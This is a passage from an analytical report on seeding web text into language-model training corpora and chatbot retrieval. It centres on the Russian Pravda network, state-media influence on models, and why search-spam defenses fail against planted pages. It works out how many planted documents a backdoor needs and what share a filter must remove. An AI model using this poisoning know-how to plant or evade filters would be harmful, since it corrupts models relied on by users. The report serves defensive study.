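The estimate is rough because the Serbian-language site published more than half of the sampled articles. Without that site, the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. But the sample left out the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The American Sunlight Project therefore thinks the true figure is higher than its estimate, though it wrote only of "at least 3 million" in its press announcement.

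Eight days after ASP's report, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, used the same number to make a much stronger claim. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". ASP had estimated a publishing rate from a sample taken in early 2025. It had not counted the 2024 articles and could not tell how many of them any AI system had used. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* gives a total of just over 3.7 million articles for the whole network, which suggests that the pace ASP estimated was fairly new.

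Hardly anybody seems to read these articles. ASP cites an estimate by the traffic service Similarweb that the American site received 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. If the site published as fast then as it did in January, it posted more than 50 articles for every visit. Half of the 67 Telegram channels that the sites linked to had eight subscribers or fewer. Only 12 of the network's X accounts still worked. They had 18 to 57 followers each, and all followed one another.

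The Pravda sites are also unpleasant to use. They have no search function, scrolling sometimes fails, pictures overlap, and the translation software often turns BRICS, the group of emerging economies, into "BRIKS". By contrast, the site of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has clear menus and a working search. ASP concluded that the Pravda sites' most likely intended readers are machines, including both search engines' crawlers and the programs that collect text for language models, so its conclusion covers ranking as well as inclusion.

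### Evidence about purpose

The volume, the copying, the poor design and the small audience are well documented, but the operators' purpose is inferred. ASP lists three possible motives and says they may reinforce one another. One is LLM grooming, its name for seeding aimed at language models. Another is saturation, which makes people, news sites and encyclopedias more likely to pick up the material. The third relies on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim they have seen several times, especially from seemingly separate sources.

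DFRLab offered a different motive in February 2025, writing that the sites repost and translate material to reach a wider audience and get around sanctions. Many of the outlets the network copies face restrictions in the United States, Canada and the EU, so a copy on an unfamiliar domain can reach readers that the original can't. By its April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab considered it almost certain that the network aimed to shape the answers of language models.

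Several arguments for that view are weaker than they look. ASP says the network appeared in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. But in a footnote to the same report, ASP dates the network's founding to early 2022, and DFRLab also says the sites emerged from 2022 onwards. If the earlier date is right, the network began before ChatGPT was released, although its operators could have adopted a new purpose later.

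ASP also cites Viginum's finding that the sites use search engine optimization. This shows an interest in automated readers, but search engine optimization is usually meant to improve ranking. DFRLab says the English-language site's sitemap, a file listing its pages, made it easier for Common Crawl to collect the site, but sitemaps help search engines' crawlers in the same way.

Small audiences are ambiguous evidence too. An operation may have few visitors because it is seeding a corpus and doesn't need them, or because it is spamming search engines and its pages fail to rank. The operators' neglect of their pages' appearance is better evidence of seeding, since even a spammer normally wants visitors to stay.

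NewsGuard's summary quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, as evidence of deliberate intent. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that officials had heard the idea, but Dougan is known for a separate network of fake news sites, so the remark is only indirect evidence about the people who run Pravda.

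### What reached Common Crawl and Llama

DFRLab's audit looked for several propaganda operations in Common Crawl and then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base could recite their articles.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable for most articles |
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
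| RRN, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| News sites of the pro-Chinese Glassbridge network | Pages without the article text | Nothing |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One almost word for word, plus companies' contact details |

The growth in archived Pravda pages is the audit's clearest finding about inclusion. DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's crawler had begun to treat the domain as more valuable, which would fit a crawler that sets priorities partly by links. Even so, Common Crawl had probably collected fewer than one in six of the 257,800 articles that the main English portal had published at the time of the count in *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*.

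Archived pages must still pass a corpus builder's filters, and the audit did not follow the 40,000 pages through any. If they fared like the average document in Dolma 3, of which one in 26 survived up to the quality cut, about 1,500 would remain. If they fared like the English pages in the tarpit researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, about 12,000 would. Both estimates exceed the 250 documents that DFRLab cites as enough to compromise a model, though deduplication would lower them because the network posts the same article on many sites.

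But the comparison with 250 documents is misleading, because that number comes from Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment, in which no other text competed with the planted documents. An article claiming that Ukraine started the war competes with many others on the same subject. DFRLab also writes that only full retraining can repair a model that has absorbed such material. But ordinary post-training removed most of the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, so retraining isn't always the only remedy, though even those models were small.

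The audit provides even less evidence about whether Pravda text has changed a model. Most of the network's articles are newer than Llama's training data, so the recitation test could not cover them. DFRLab's statement that propaganda has already compromised training data is based on the other material in the table.

The most successful items there came from ordinary publishing. RT wrote its biolabs article for human readers. The press release that the model reproduced almost word for word was an advertisement by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, for a documentary on the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War. CGTN presumably hoped journalists and viewers would see it before a summit President Biden was hosting that month.

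By contrast, the test recovered nothing from RRN, though that doesn't prove the model never trained on its pages. The Glassbridge news pages failed the test because a script loads their text, which never reached the archive. A search spammer would have noticed this quickly, since a search engine that couldn't read the text would not rank the page. The Glassbridge operators had no reason to notice unless they were seeding, and their design suggests that they weren't, or at least that they hadn't tested it.

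### Ranking in live retrieval

Most reports of Pravda material in chatbots concern live retrieval. A chatbot that searches the web turns the user's question into a query, picks some of the results and passes their text to the language model along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. A page affects the answer only if the system picks it, so pages compete for a query as they do in web search.

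Systems often pick pages by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* that of a document, a common score is the cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The score is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. It measures only relevance, so an obscure page that repeats a false claim in nearly the same words as the question can score higher than a careful article on the wider subject. Chatbots that rely on a commercial search engine also benefit from whatever signals of importance that engine uses.

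Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of pages matters in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They asked four models 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and retrieved the articles with the highest cosine similarity from a collection of state media. In half of the 16 combinations of model and article collection, the articles lowered the models' agreement with reference answers, and in two they raised it. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight combinations, but the reference answers also came from Wikipedia, so this comparison favors Wikipedia.

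When the system answered questions in each country's language using only that country's state media, the models' answers differed most across languages. The differences were largest when the articles came from those countries' English-language outlets, which address foreigners. When the system drew on state media from all the countries claiming a territory, the answers became more consistent across languages. A propagandist therefore gains more by filling all the retrieved results than by sharing them with opponents, just as a spammer gains from pushing rivals off the first page. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now old, and the researchers leave it to later work to check whether the results hold for newer ones.

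Success in live retrieval is also easier to reverse than success in a corpus. DFRLab notes that a chatbot's operator can block a domain as soon as someone identifies it. But a model that has trained on the domain's text keeps what it learned until further training changes it.

### Manipulation or data voids?

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit drew wide attention to the Pravda network. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, on 15 false claims that 150 Pravda sites had spread, according to the part of its report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim 33.5% of the time, identified it as disinformation 48.2% of the time and gave an inconclusive answer 18.2% of the time.

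In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a different audit on April 22, 2025 and got a far lower figure. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

NewsGuard's earlier practice gives some support to the last criticism. In June 2024 it tested chatbots on claims from Dougan's network and reported that they repeated the claims 31.75% of the time. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, 152 of the 570 answers stated the falsehood outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Counting only the 152 lowers the rate to 26.7%.

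| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Material | 15 false claims spread by Pravda sites | 13 prompts, 5 of them from NewsGuard |
| Repeated the false claim | about 33% | 5% (21 of 416 answers) |

Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard. They wrote three more about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five about very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as details about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They entered each prompt in each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

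Only 34 answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, all in reply to the narrower prompts. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14 citations in 160 answers, the specific prompts produced 20 in 160, and the broad prompts produced none in 96. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have led chatbots to cite Pravda on all kinds of subjects. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, subjects on which better sources were scarce.

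The citations are good evidence that data voids matter, but poor evidence against corpus seeding, because models normally don't cite text they absorbed in training. Common Crawl held only 37 articles from Pravda's English site five months before the test, so if it is a guide, few Pravda articles could have been in the training data. The audit therefore mainly measured how well Pravda pages ranked in live retrieval.

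Data voids and deliberate manipulation are also compatible explanations. A manipulator, like a search spammer, should expect to succeed on rare queries and fail on broad subjects. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does so, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids without looking for them, much as spammers used whole dictionaries to match rare queries. Lawfare treats some chatbot failures as unintended consequences of propaganda spreading across the web and others as the result of deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots.

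The results for individual chatbots complicate both explanations. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that repeated false claims, and its rate was 13.5% in each city, but almost all the citations of Pravda came from Copilot. If all 34 citations did, Copilot cited the network in about a third of its answers. Only four answers in the whole audit used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most of the false answers must have had some other source. The chatbots may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or agreed with the wording of the prompt. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that the models made up some of the answers, though they consider this unlikely because different chatbots gave the same false answers to the same prompts.

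The audit is small, with 416 answers to only 13 prompts. NewsGuard covered more chatbots, but both studies chose subjects for their connection with Russian propaganda, so neither shows how often ordinary users receive false claims. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish aggregated data on what people actually ask.

### Help from other websites

The Pravda sites have also gained links and citations from websites outside the network, which could improve both their ranking and their chances of inclusion. *Link by link*, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, found that about 900 websites, from major news outlets to fringe blogs, linked to Pravda articles within a year. A sample of more than 300 English-language sites included national and local American news organizations.

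These links can help the network even when the author disapproves, because PageRank and harmonic centrality count a link in an article that debunks a false story the same as a link in one that endorses it. Links from well-known sites are especially valuable for harmonic centrality, because if a newspaper links to Pravda, every site that links to the newspaper is at most two links away from Pravda. Such links may be part of why Common Crawl began to archive more of the network, but nobody seems to have tested this.

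Other people's pages can also carry the network's claims directly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports citations of Pravda sites on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. Some of the notes and posts debunked pro-Kremlin claims and others defended them. If a Wikipedia editor relies on a Pravda article, its claim enters a source that corpus builders value highly, even if a filter removes the Pravda page. DFRLab also found that ChatGPT and Gemini used material from Pravda sites without disclosing the network's links to Russia, although some of the reports they cited documented those links.

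### State media in training corpora

Governments that control large news organizations can get far more text into corpora than the Pravda network has, without aiming at language models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, then looked for overlapping text in the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl.

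To find matches, they broke each document into five-word sequences and compared the sequences by cosine similarity. Two documents matched if the similarity was at least 0.2, a level at which human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the search term.

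Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Other websites had evidently copied or quoted the rest, so the state's text reached the corpus largely through pages the state didn't run.

Waight and colleagues also found signs of this material in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, and the models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases correctly. These rates were at least as high as those for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general.

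To see whether such text changes a model's opinions, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese, and then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's government were more favorable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a smaller effect. The effect survived post-training, unlike most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, perhaps because the post-training was in English and the test questions were in Chinese. But the researchers trained the model on the articles in concentrated form, so the experiment can't show how many scripted articles it would take to have this effect in a normal corpus.

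Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, they judged the Chinese version more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language. The less free a country's press was, the more favorably models tended to describe its government in the national language relative to English. This is a correlation, and the researchers don't regard any one of their studies as decisive, but together the studies are strong evidence that state-controlled text influences models.

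Most of this isn't corpus seeding by the definition used here. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, though they warn that governments may start to exploit it. The scripts were presumably written to persuade Chinese readers, and their inclusion in training data was a side effect.

The state media collection that Li, Haider and colleagues used in their retrieval experiment contains 118 million articles from 136 countries. It includes every page from state media outlets that they could identify in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but the share was much larger in some languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% of all Uyghur pages. More than half of the Uyghur state media pages came from government-controlled outlets, and the rest from independent state or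 public media.

Among the English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of this increase depends on the researchers' use of 2025 labels for all years, because those labels, unlike the 2024 ones, count Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. Controlled outlets published more from 2016, but the jump after 2024 happened mainly because independent outlets began blocking crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. A government can therefore increase its share of a corpus without publishing anything new if competing outlets block crawlers.

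Russia's official outlets supplied 8.26 million pages of the English collection, counting repeated captures of the same article. Removing repeats cuts the whole collection by about half. The English-language Pravda site had about 40,000 articles in Common Crawl before any filtering. Even if all of them reached a training corpus, they would add very little to the volume of Russian state material already there. They could matter more on subjects that the official outlets hardly cover, but the network copies most of what it publishes from such outlets.

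## Which search defenses lose their force when the goal is inclusion?

A search engine can leave a spam page in its index as long as searchers don't see it. Most of its defenses therefore make a high ranking hard to get, and a few make one less profitable. A corpus seeder doesn't need a high ranking and may have nothing to sell.

### Demotion

Under Google's spam policies, a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or be removed from the results. Demotion is the more cautious choice, since searchers can still find an honest page demoted by mistake.

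A site can lose many of its visitors when a search engine demotes it. *It's the algorithm* reports an experiment on a web search engine, with nearly half a million observations of people whose results contained links to misinformation websites. Demoting those sites cut engagement with them by more than half, while giving users extra information had no statistically significant effect. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) tests changes to how links affect ranking, because sites known for misinformation often use manipulative search optimization. It also measures success by traffic, looking for changes that send fewer visitors to unreliable news sites without hurting reliable ones.

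Demoting a spam page to 500th place solves the search engine's problem. At ten results per page, the spam is on the fiftieth page, where almost nobody will look. A corpus seeder can still succeed without search visitors, because a page ranked 500th counts as one document in a corpus, just like the page ranked first.

Google penalizes some sites for hosting other people's content mainly to exploit the host's good standing, but it doesn't apply these penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area. So the same page may rank low in Chicago and higher in Paris, but a crawler collects the same text either way.

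The nearest equivalent to search demotion in corpus building is to sample low-scoring text less often, as Dolma 3's builders did with their quality tiers. This only reduces a seeder's text in proportion to the sampling rate. If a builder samples half the documents in a tier, about 125 of 250 planted documents are included, and the seeder can make up the loss by publishing 500. Doubling the number of pages would do little for a spammer who has fallen from first place to 500th.

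### Discounting links

Spam farms collect the small score that every page receives from random jumps. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving that starting score only to pages that a person has checked. They relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Reverse all the links on the web and compute PageRank. The highest scores go to pages from which a reader can reach many others, which makes them useful starting points.
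2. Have an expert inspect the top pages on this list and keep the good ones as starting pages.
3. Let PageRank's random reader jump only to the starting pages, and no longer to any page on the web.
4. Recompute every page's score with this change.

With *c* as the damping factor, the result is:

TrustRank(page) = (1 − c) × s + c × Σ TrustRank(linking page) / (number of links on the linking page)

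Here *s* is 1 divided by the number of starting pages if the page is one of them, and 0 otherwise. Trust shrinks each time it passes through a link, and a page with many links passes little through each. A spam farm with no links from outside scores zero at any size, even with the 217,600 boosting pages in the earlier example, because none of its pages has any trust to pass on.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had crawled by August 2003. Gyöngyi inspected 1,250 candidates and kept 178 as starting sites. The researchers then sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and Gyöngyi inspected 50 sites from each group. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest group. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam, and the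 spam sites from that second group fell an average of seven groups.

The method can't distinguish good sites from bad ones if no other site links to them. In the paper's seven-page example, an honest page without incoming links gets a trust score of 0, lower than all three spam pages. In the AltaVista data, more than 13 million sites, about 43% of the total, had no incoming links from other sites. Those sites scored zero unless they were starting sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues accepted this because such sites rank low anyway, so it was "not critical to separate good and bad sites among them".

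For a corpus builder, each of those 13 million sites is a source of text. Crawlers are less likely to visit a site without links, as Common Crawl's use of link scores suggests, but AltaVista had evidently collected these sites.

In 2006 the same three researchers and Pavel Berkhin proposed spam mass, which estimates how much of a page's PageRank comes from spam. The engine computes PageRank twice, first in the ordinary way and then with random jumps landing only on a large list of sites known to be good. These sites receive as big a share of the jumps as all honest sites together would normally get. The second score estimates how much of the page's PageRank comes from good sites, and the rest is its spam mass:

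spam mass = PR(page) − PR from good sites(page)

relative spam mass = 1 − PR from good sites(page) / PR(page)

Suppose the target of a spam farm has a PageRank 46 times the average, and good sites contribute only 1 of those 46 units. Its relative spam mass is 1 − 1/46, or about 0.98. If a newspaper has the same PageRank but gets 40 units from good sites, its relative spam mass is about 0.13. The engine can therefore flag the spam page and leave the newspaper alone.

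A new page without incoming links gets all its PageRank from random jumps to it. Unless it is on the list of good sites, its relative spam mass is 1, the highest possible value, whether it is an honest new blog or a seeder's page. The method therefore flags only pages whose PageRank exceeds a minimum. This minimum suits an engine looking for pages that benefit from link spam, but it exempts any seeder who doesn't build links.

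Defenses against comment spam also lose force when the goal is inclusion. Gyöngyi and colleagues warn that spammers can trick good sites into linking to bad ones by posting links on unmoderated message boards. Google lists forum comments with links worded for ranking as a form of link spam, and site owners can mark a link so that it passes on no ranking credit. These measures make a comment spammer's link worthless but leave the comment's text on the page. A seeder's comment doesn't need a link, and the page it sits on may have earned a high trust score.

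### Crowding out

Search engines also have a defense that doesn't require detecting spam. If ten legitimate pages outrank a spam page, it drops off the first page of results.

The measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that this usually works fairly well. In 15 of their 16 brands and product groups, the peak daily share of spam was lower in the top ten than in the top 100. For Ugg boots the peaks were 18% and 38%, and for Louis Vuitton 21% and 37%. For the clothing brand Moncler they were 40% and 42%, so honest pages had little advantage. Abercrombie was the exception, with 13% in the top ten and 11% in the top 100. Google's other defenses must also have contributed to these differences.

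In a corpus, an honest page can only dilute a planted one. In the earlier carmaker example, 250 planted pages made up 11% of the text on the question. To reduce their share to 1%, other people would have to publish another 22,750 pages that contradict them, all of which would have to get into the corpus. Ten better pages would be enough to push the planted pages off the first page of search results.

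Dilution does nothing against a backdoor with a rare trigger, just as crowding out fails in search when the subject is a data void.

### Checking what users see

People who check for spam can concentrate on pages that searchers are likely to see. The first ten results for a million common queries contain at most 10 million different pages, or 0.5% of a Common Crawl release of 2 billion. Human ratings and click records also mainly cover pages that searchers are likely to see.

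To test TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues grouped sites by PageRank and sampled those with high PageRank more heavily than a random sample would, because spam on those sites appears near the top of the results more often. Gyöngyi inspected 50 sites from each group, though the top group contained only 86 and the lowest about 5 million. He found small sites harder to judge because they offer less evidence. The inspections took weeks.

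A corpus builder has no equivalent of the first page of search results on which to focus checks. If checkers inspected a random 1% of documents and recognized every planted one, they would find two or three of 250. They would have to inspect more than 60% of the corpus to leave fewer than 100, the number at which the gibberish backdoor failed. Random checking is therefore impractical on its own, though finding one planted document might lead investigators to others that resemble it.

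### Cutting off the money

Payment blocking, domain seizures and warning labels all reduce what a spammer earns from visitors, but they have worked very differently in practice.

Payment blocking has the best record. When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank, or acquiring bank, requests the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) cite their earlier finding that three acquiring banks served the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam emails they had studied. An investigator can identify a shop's acquiring bank by placing a test order.

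Krebs on Security (2012), journalist Brian Krebs's blog, describes the next steps. Companies whose trademarks the shops had infringed used data from test orders to complain to Visa. The card networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the network warns the shop's bank, mentioning possible fines, and the bank investigates.

The shop can lose money it has already taken in, as well as its ability to take payments. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. If a shop takes $1 million a month, the bank may hold up to $600,000 at any time, and the shop can lose all of it if the bank acts on a complaint of criminal activity. A spammer can replace a suspended domain within minutes, but McCoy and colleagues estimate that replacing a bank can take weeks.

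Researchers found that a focused campaign of complaints sharply reduced sales of counterfeit software by card. A less careful campaign against counterfeit medicines had weaker effects, though some sales programs closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer customers completed their orders.

Sellers then adapted. McCoy's later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, described rogue payment companies that try to recognize and block test purchases while letting real orders through. Much of this trade advertised by email, but search spam seems to have the same weak point. When Wang and colleagues bought from shops selling counterfeit luxury goods, only three banks processed the payments.

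Domain seizures did less damage. Two firms acting for brand owners obtained court orders against almost 40,000 domains between February 2012 and July 2014, but Wang and colleagues saw only 290 (3.9%) of the 7,484 shops they had found through search results get seized. The campaigns redirected customers from 187 of the 290 to new shops, on average within 7 days for one firm's seizures and 15 days for the other's. When a brand owner seized one campaign's British Abercrombie shop, that shop's orders fell immediately, but the campaign's other shops sold as much as before.

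Google's warning labels reached even fewer pages. Google adds "This site may be hacked" to results from sites it believes someone has broken into. Although most of the pages leading to the counterfeit shops were on hacked sites, only 2.5% of the spam results carried the warning. It appeared on average 13 to 32 days after a page entered the results. Google also labeled only a site's home page. Wang and colleagues calculate that labeling every spam result on the same sites would have produced about 50% more labels.

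A seeder who sells nothing has no customers for a warning label to scare away and no merchant account for a test order to expose. Google shows its warning beside the search result, so a crawler downloads the same page with or without it. A contractor such as Clock Tower X does have income, but its client pays it directly.

A domain seizure can still hurt a seeder, because it takes the page off the web. But the counterfeit shops' domains were seized for trademark infringement, and most propaganda doesn't infringe a trademark. If a seizure takes as long as it did for those shops, a crawler may also well have archived the seeder's page by then.

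### Seeders with something to sell

Marketers who seed text ultimately want sales, so measures that cut off revenue could in principle work against them. But the complaints to Visa concerned illegal goods, and a company that plants flattering comments about a legal car or kitchen appliance doesn't break the rule against such goods, even if the comments are false. Investigators would also struggle to show who planted the comments, since a recommendation doesn't have to link to the seller.

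Domain seizures may hurt counterfeiters more when they seed training data than when they spam search engines. A search campaign can point its pages to a new domain after a seizure. But if a model has learned the seized address in training, the counterfeiter can't change it, and customers who followed it would reach a legal notice until a developer released a model trained on newer text. Nobody seems to have documented such a case.

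### Search rules for AI answers

Marketers who don't want to wait for a model to be trained on new data can try to influence live retrieval. Pages still compete to be retrieved, so demotion, discounted links and crowding out can all keep a spam page out of a chatbot's answer.

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified in its documentation that its spam policies cover AI-written answers in Google Search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the change applied existing rules rather than adding new ones. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may take action against sites that use spam tactics to get themselves or their brands into these answers.

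Google now defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems into "featuring content prominently", and gives manipulating AI responses in Google Search as an example. The definition is no longer limited to ranking, but it still concerns what searchers see and doesn't mention text meant for a model's training data.

Many of the individual rules also depend on the publisher's purpose. Google defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages primarily to manipulate search rankings, and its examples include automatically translating copied material and setting up multiple sites to hide the scale of an operation. These methods closely match how the Pravda network works. If its operators publish only to get into training corpora, their purpose falls outside the definition, though Google could hardly know that and says it may act against any spam it detects.

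Under the policy, publishers who host such material should exclude it from Google Search. An excluded page can stay on the web, where other crawlers may still collect it.

The rules also leave open two routes into training data. Google's policy on exploiting a host site's good standing lists press release services and comment sections among its examples of acceptable uses. This is sensible for search, since both have legitimate uses. But Graf and colleagues studied comments as a route into training data, and advertisers' contact details reached Llama 3.1 through press releases.

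### Removal

Removal is the search penalty that most resembles corpus filtering. Gyöngyi and colleagues write that when an engine's staff identify a spam page, the engine stops crawling it and no longer indexes its content. This penalty determines whether a page is included at all, so relevance and link building can't help a page that has been removed. If a company ran a search engine and built its corpus from the same index, each removal could protect both.

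Google's spam removals don't protect corpus builders outside the company. Google doesn't give them a list of the pages it has removed, and a page missing from Google may still be in Common Crawl. Even a complete list would probably miss many seeders, because a search company has little reason to investigate pages that never rank.

An engine can also remove pages by score. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggest using TrustRank to filter an index as well as to order results. Keeping only the top ten of their trust groups would have retained 55% of the good sites in their test sample, and 14% of the sites kept would still have been spam. Excluding every site with a trust score of zero would also have removed the 13 million sites without incoming links. Searchers would hardly notice, since those sites rank low, but a corpus builder would lose the text of every honest site among them.

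## Which defenses still work, and how complete must they be?

Removal can hurt a seeder as much as a spammer, and corpus builders remove most of the pages they collect. But they designed their filters for junk, whose authors mostly don't care whether it gets into a corpus. A filter that misses one junk page in ten is still useful because a little junk does a model little harm, but the same miss rate may make it useless against planted pages if a few hundred of them are enough to influence a model.

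### How much does a filter have to remove?

Suppose that a builder's pool of candidate pages contains M planted ones, and that the seeder succeeds if n of them reach the corpus. The filter stops the seeder only if fewer than n get through, so it has to remove more than this share of them:

share to remove = 1 − n/M

In the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, n was 250. For M, we can take the approximately 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl. The filter would then have to remove more than 1 − 250/40,000, or about 99.4%, of the pages. The table adds other pool sizes and a second column for an effect that needs ten times as many documents.

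| Planted pages in the pool | Share to remove if 250 are enough | Share to remove if 2,500 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | none |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 75% |
| 40,000 | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| 257,800 (all articles on the main English Pravda portal when DFRLab counted them) | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Nothing suggests that the Pravda pages contain a backdoor, so they only illustrate the scale. Researchers have shown that 250 documents are enough only for simple backdoors. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents failed, so the threshold lies between 100 and 250. A cautious builder would therefore try to leave fewer than 100 of the 40,000 pages, which means removing more than 99.75% of them. More complicated behavior seems to take more text, since 2,500 documents only slightly affected the agent that Hu and colleagues trained. Hu and colleagues still conclude that filters need near-perfect recall,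 which means finding nearly every planted document.

Several filters can share the work of removing these pages. If Dolma 3's ordinary filters treated the Pravda pages like average documents, about 1,500 of the 40,000 would remain before the quality cut, and a further filter would need to remove 83% of those. With the higher FineWeb estimate of 12,000 remaining pages, it would need to remove 98%. But pages that have already passed several filters are probably the most convincing ones, so they may be harder for the next filter to detect.

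If the planted text's share of a topic determines how far a model's beliefs shift, a filter can reduce the shift without getting the planted pages below a fixed number. Suppose 40,000 planted pages make a claim and 20,000 honest pages contradict it, so that planted pages make up 67% of the text on the question. A filter that removes 90% of them cuts this share to 17%. Against a simple backdoor, the same filter leaves 4,000 planted pages, sixteen times as many as the attacker needs.

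### Blocklists and limits on pages per site

A blocklist removes every page from certain web addresses, regardless of their content. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) of the Common Crawl Foundation notes that training pipelines otherwise filter pages only by their text, except in collections that start from links shared on social networks.

One blocklist entry would remove all 40,000 pages of the English Pravda site, so a blocklist can easily remove 99.4% of the pages from a site that somebody has identified. Finding every site is harder. The whole network has published about 3.7 million articles. If these were spread evenly over 97 sites, each site would hold about 38,000, and a list that missed one site could let through 150 times the number needed for a backdoor. Lists also go out of date, and one from early 2024 would have missed most of the Pravda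 sites known a year later. Blocklists can also miss copies on other people's sites. Most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found was outside known government or news domains.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde tried to filter propaganda out of the training data for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 34 European languages. Tilde first used blocklists of sites linked to propaganda, drawing on the work of regulators such as Latvia's media council. The blocklists were evidently far from complete, because the remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Tilde then used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups with similar vocabulary, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian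 documents.

A builder could also limit the number of pages from any one site. A limit of 100 would cut the English Pravda site from 40,000 pages to 100, the number at which the gibberish backdoor failed. But 97 sites could still supply 9,700 pages, and an individual could reach 250 pages with three sites at a few dollars per domain. The limit would also cut Wikipedia to 100 articles unless the builder exempted it. A builder therefore needs some measure of which sites deserve higher limits, and link scores are an obvious candidate.

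### Finding pages that belong together

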